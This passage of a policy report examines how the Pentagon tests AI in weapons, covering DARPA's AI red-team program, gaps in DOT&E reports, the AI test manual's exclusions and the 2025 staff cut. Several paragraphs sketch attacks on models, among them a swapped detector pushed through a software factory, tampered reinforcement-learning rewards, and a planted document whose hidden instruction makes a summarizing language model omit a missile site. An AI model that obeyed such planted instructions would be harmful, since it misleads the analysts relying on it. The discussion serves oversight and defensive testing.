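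The work could eventually reach ordinary weapons tests. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said the program's partners included the Director's office, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. His 2025 presentation had pointed out that no organization in the department had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams, so a successful exercise would not by itself produce a team that weapons programs could request.

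The vehicles may reach troops first. A bidder's question in the FAQ identified the ground system as RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and the agency's answer did not correct this. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), DARPA announced on January 14, 2026, that RACER had finished its final tests and was ready for military use. The announcement came about two weeks before DARPA awarded the first known SABER contracts.

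## What the Pentagon's test reports say about AI and what they leave uncovered

DARPA's red team is working on research vehicles, while the Director's office oversees the weapons that the services buy. The office's annual reports are the main public source on how testers have treated the AI inside those weapons. In the reports for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, no clear public example has emerged of a cooperative or adversarial assessment that attacked a weapon's model or data pipeline.

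The executive summaries for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which describe the most common problems in each year's tests, do not mention an attack on a model either. This fits Bastian's 2025 account that AI versions of the two assessments did not yet exist. However, a brief mention would be easy to overlook among dozens of program entries a year.

### Programs with a link to AI

The Director's *Oversight List* named every system under oversight on September 30, 2024. Several could plausibly have used machine learning, including the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, its autonomous transport vehicle, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node ground station, and the Navy's large and medium robotic ships. The list gives only names, so it does not show which of them contained a trained model.

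Despite its name, the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle may have had little AI to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a vehicle that would scout ahead of crewed fighting vehicles and guard their flanks, controlled by an operator in one of them. The Army hoped that AI and better navigation might eventually let one operator control several vehicles, or let the vehicles act more independently. A cyber test of an early version might therefore have covered the radio link and the steering computer but no AI model.

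The Director's annual report for fiscal year 2025 has no separate entry for the combat vehicle, the transport vehicle, the ground station or the large and medium robotic ships. Some of these programs may have left oversight by then, and others may have had no test to report. The report's account of threat intelligence mentions the transport vehicle, but only in describing preparations to test its lidar against lasers.

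The Cyber Assessment Program listed three AI assessments for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but the office published no results from them.

### Unreported tests and tests that never happened

Testers may have attacked models without disclosing it publicly. The office puts many cyber findings in classified reports, and a flaw in a fielded model would be a good reason for secrecy. Suppose red teams had attacked the models in five weapons and each attack had an independent 10 percent chance of appearing in a public entry. The chance that none appeared would be 59 percent (0.9 to the fifth power).

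The title of an approved test plan identifies the system and the phase, but not the components that the team may attack. A list from the Director's office includes plans for a cooperative assessment of a cannon-armed version of the Marine Corps' Amphibious Combat Vehicle and an adversarial assessment of an update to the Air Operations Center, which the Air Force uses to plan and direct air campaigns. An approved plan also does not prove that the test took place.

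The office sometimes states that a test did not happen. Its 2025 entry on digital modernization, which covers the Pentagon's office software, login systems and networks, reports that no operationally realistic testing took place that year apart from one cyber assessment. Neither executive summary includes a comparable statement about the AI models in weapons.

Full assessments of models have probably been rare, since the department had no established procedure for them in 2025 and red teams were scarce even for ordinary cyber tests. These facts are stronger evidence than the lack of any mention in the annual reports. They do not rule out a classified test of a single important weapon, or a laboratory attack that the testers never counted as part of either assessment.

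A document for Congress might answer some of these questions. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for work on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", and the 2025 annual report lists the action as complete, with the Director's office as the lead. The entry gives no findings, and "complete" means only that the office had done what the committee asked, not that anyone had finished testing the survivability of AI systems.

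### Gaps that the Director's office reports

The 2025 annual report describes many things that testers lack or could not do. The table sorts those related to AI by how closely they concern the models in American weapons.

| Gap or recommendation | Connection with models |
|---|---|
| The workforce needs expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. | Direct, but with no specific mention of attacks |
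| The department should invest in credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems. | Direct where a model controls the system, but again with no mention of attacks |
| Test ranges need to imitate enemy systems that use AI. | By implication, because the AI is the enemy's |
| Cyber teams need more expertise in attack and defense methods based on AI. | By implication, because the AI is a tool for hackers and defenders |
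| Some networks and subsystems were off limits to cyber testers. | By implication, if a model or its data were on them |
| Some survivability plans did not cover the whole architecture or every non-kinetic threat. | By implication, if the plan left out the data pipeline |
| Testers should assess software factories and supply chains. | By implication, if the model passes through them |

The office's stated need for AI expertise in cyber teams covers using AI to attack and defend networks, but does not clearly cover attacking an AI model, which takes different skills.

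A software factory is a shared set of tools and computers that acquisition programs use to write, check and deliver software. If the example drone's program packaged its object detector there, an intruder could replace the detector in every drone with a single update. Testers who attacked one finished drone would not learn how hard this would be. The office's recommendation to assess the factories would cover the intruder's route, but it does not mention training data. A team could inspect a factory's servers without looking at any labeled pictures.

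The concern about suppliers is at least a year older. According to the Director's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, the office often approved plans on the condition that testers examine the supply chain and include every potential route for a cyberattack. It also recommended that test teams completely restore a system after an attack. For the drone, that would have to include returning to a detector that people could trust, although the office did not say this.

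A program can have an approved plan that the Director's office considers incomplete. In fiscal year 2025, the office rejected one test plan and one master plan, both because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations. It commonly approved other documents with caveats, often because survivability planning was incomplete. The public summary does not show how many programs later corrected the problem.

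### Work on AI test methods

The office had begun to address some of the gaps before its staff shrank. The fiscal year 2024 update to the Director's *Strategy Implementation Plan* included the goal of adequately assessing the "operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems. Researchers were building a shared software platform, which the office called a test harness, and working through example cases on it so that testers could try different methods. The office also held a workshop on how operational testers could measure whether troops trust autonomous and AI systems appropriately.

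Another project's developers built a program to help red teams. It reads a software bill of materials, which lists a piece of software's components, and matches them to known vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them. It might find an outdated library that the drone's detector uses to open image files, but not a mislabeled tank.

These projects were preparations, and none of them attacked a model in a weapon. The office did not report how many test agencies had started using them. Bertuca reported in January 2025 that the office expected its new manuals to help testers with persistent problems, but that the testers still needed more resources.

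### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

The Defense Department's AI manual, which took effect on December 9, 2024, excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for them matured, but the December 2024 version still appears to be in force. The Director's office has since promised to overhaul its manuals in general, but has given no public date for adding the excluded kinds of AI.

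The exclusion is understandable. Testers can score the drone's detector by comparing its answers with correct labels, because each picture either contains a tank or does not. Suppose another drone had learned to dodge interceptor missiles through reinforcement learning, trying millions of maneuvers in a simulator and receiving a reward whenever it survived. Testers would have no correct label for each turn, so they would have to judge whole flights. An attacker might also tamper with the reward or the simulator, neither of which exists for the detector.

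Generative AI creates different problems. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports could produce many acceptable summaries of the same documents, and an otherwise good one might omit the most important fact. An enemy could plant a document containing a hidden instruction to leave out a missile site. Testers would need to check whether the model followed the instruction and whether an analyst noticed the omission.

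The exclusion doesn't allow a program to skip testing. The statutes still require operational tests of major weapons, and the department's general instruction and its survivability manual still apply. But the program lacks specific direction on these models, so testers would have to negotiate, program by program, which attacks to try on a language model and which data to withhold from its developers.

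It is also unclear which kinds of AI the manual covers. It includes "advanced deep learning techniques", which are the basis of most generative AI, and its examples of conditions that planners must consider include hallucinations, a problem usually associated with generative AI. It also calls for testers to describe unexpected behavior as a system learns from the data it receives in use. If a drone found its targets with a supervised detector and steered with a reinforcement-learning model, the manual would apply only to the detector, although an attack on either model could make the mission fail.

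The Director's office has been trying out generative AI for its own work. Its 2024 strategy update describes research into using large language models to speed up evaluations, and an early tool that summarizes threat documents and answers questions about them. Although these tools don't control weapons, a planner who relied on a wrong summary could leave a real threat out of a test, so the office has its own reason to develop ways of testing such models.

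### The 2025 staff cut

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorized civilian positions in each part of the office. The totals are sums of GAO's figures.

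| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained some positions by January 2026, especially in space warfare and the Cyber Assessment Program. Land warfare had lost 15 of its 19 positions and regained only one. No unit in the table is dedicated to AI, so the figures do not show how many AI specialists the office lost.

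Published percentages for the cut differ because they are based on different counts. The order reduced the whole staff by about 52 percent, from 94 people to 45. Authorized civilian positions fell by 66 percent, from 89 to 30. The difference between 89 positions and 82 civilians may reflect vacancies. A June 2025 statement from the Office of Senator Warren (2025) put the staff reduction at 74 percent. If 30 positions remained, there would have been about 115 at the start, so the 74 percent figure probably included people or positions that the other counts left out.

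The planned budget cut was larger still. Hegseth said the reorganization would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), and Warren's office described a cut of almost 80 percent. Together, the figures imply an earlier budget of slightly more than $375 million. Eliminating 59 civilian positions would save only about $15 million, even at $250,000 each, so nearly all of the rest would have to come from contractors, test programs and other spending. Congress has since supported more money for the office.

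The shortage of people has already affected at least one cyber test. In August 2025, the Joint Interoperability Test Command assessed the security of part of the Pentagon's Microsoft-based office software. The Director's office could not observe the assessment "due to staffing shortages", but planned to review the report later. A report can omit things an observer might notice, such as whether the defenders knew when to expect the attack.

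### Why the counts of removed programs differ

The oversight list shrank from 265 systems in September 2024 to 173 in September 2025, a net reduction of 35 percent. It had included 237 to 266 systems in each of the previous four years, according to GAO.

Press accounts give other numbers. Breaking Defense reported that the list contained 173 weapons in May 2025 and that the office removed 90 of them after Hegseth's order, which would have left 83. The office's annual report and GAO's table both give 173 as the total for fiscal year 2025, so that figure almost certainly describes the list after the removals. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 removals.

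The counts of 90 and 99 could both be compatible with a net reduction of 92, because the office adds programs as well as removing them. In fiscal year 2024, it added 25 systems and removed 26, so the total fell by one. In 2025 it also merged some entries, and it removed some programs from operational test oversight while keeping them under live fire oversight. POGO's count includes the end of operational test oversight for the Army's new rifle. A count of only the programs that disappeared from the list completely could be lower.

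Officials told GAO that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, been canceled or merged with others, or no longer needed oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The public figures do not show how many removals resulted from the staff cut.

The Army-led program for a portable chemical weapons detector shows why the last of these reasons requires judgment. After a major operational test in August 2024, the developers changed the detector's algorithms to improve detection and reduce false alarms. The Director's office removed the program from oversight in July 2025 because development had stabilized, although the program had not finished retesting the changes. The office does not describe the algorithms as machine learning. But if it removed the drone's program from oversight at the same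 stage, that program could give troops a retrained detector without the Director's staff checking the retest.

The shorter list did not fully offset the loss of staff. Before the cut, the four warfare sections had 62 civilian positions for 265 systems, or about 4.3 per position. In June 2025 they had 17 positions, which would be about 10 systems each on a list of 173. By January 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 6.2, assuming the list had not changed since September. This is a rough measure of workload, because a nuclear submarine needs far more attention than a new type of ammunition, and military staff and contractors also do some of the work.

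### The department's reasons and the critics' reply

Hegseth mainly argued that the office had taken on work the law did not require. His memorandum cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. He also wanted to trust the combatant commands more, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

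Some evidence supports the argument. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The services also have their own operational test agencies, which may still test a program that leaves the Director's list.

Critics reply that the services should not be trusted with this. Warren's office pointed out that Congress created an independent testing office because the services had failed to test weapons adequately and Congress had not received the information it needed. Warren warned that the cut would lead to deaths and waste money. POGO made a similar argument, citing the M16 rifle, whose malfunctions killed American troops in combat before the testing office existed.

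The best evidence for the critics comes from GAO's interviews with the Director's action officers, who oversee individual programs. The officers said that they had received more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not identify a weapon that had done so. The expertise gap that officials named was in electronic warfare, so their account is only indirect evidence about AI.

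AI research may have been easier to cut than other work. The law requires the Director to approve test plans and report on major weapons, but it does not specifically require a software platform for trying out AI test methods or a workshop on trust. An order to eliminate non-statutory functions could therefore end research that testers need before they can judge an AI-enabled weapon. The public documents do not show which of the 2024 projects survived.

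GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of programs other than major acquisition programs, including classified programs and those on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. It also asked whether the Director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the office needs more secure workspace and a government repository for test data, which a contractor now manages. The repository could be particularly important for AI, because testers would need to keep old models and datasets to compare with new ones.

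Test planning on the faster route already had gaps before the staff cut. In fiscal year 2024, the services had 97 middle-tier programs, and the Director's office reviewed test strategies for 45 of them. The other 52 programs had not finished their strategies or had not made them available. The office judged eight of the 45 strategies inappropriate, mainly because the programs had not set aside enough resources for realistic tests, including tests under cyberattack.
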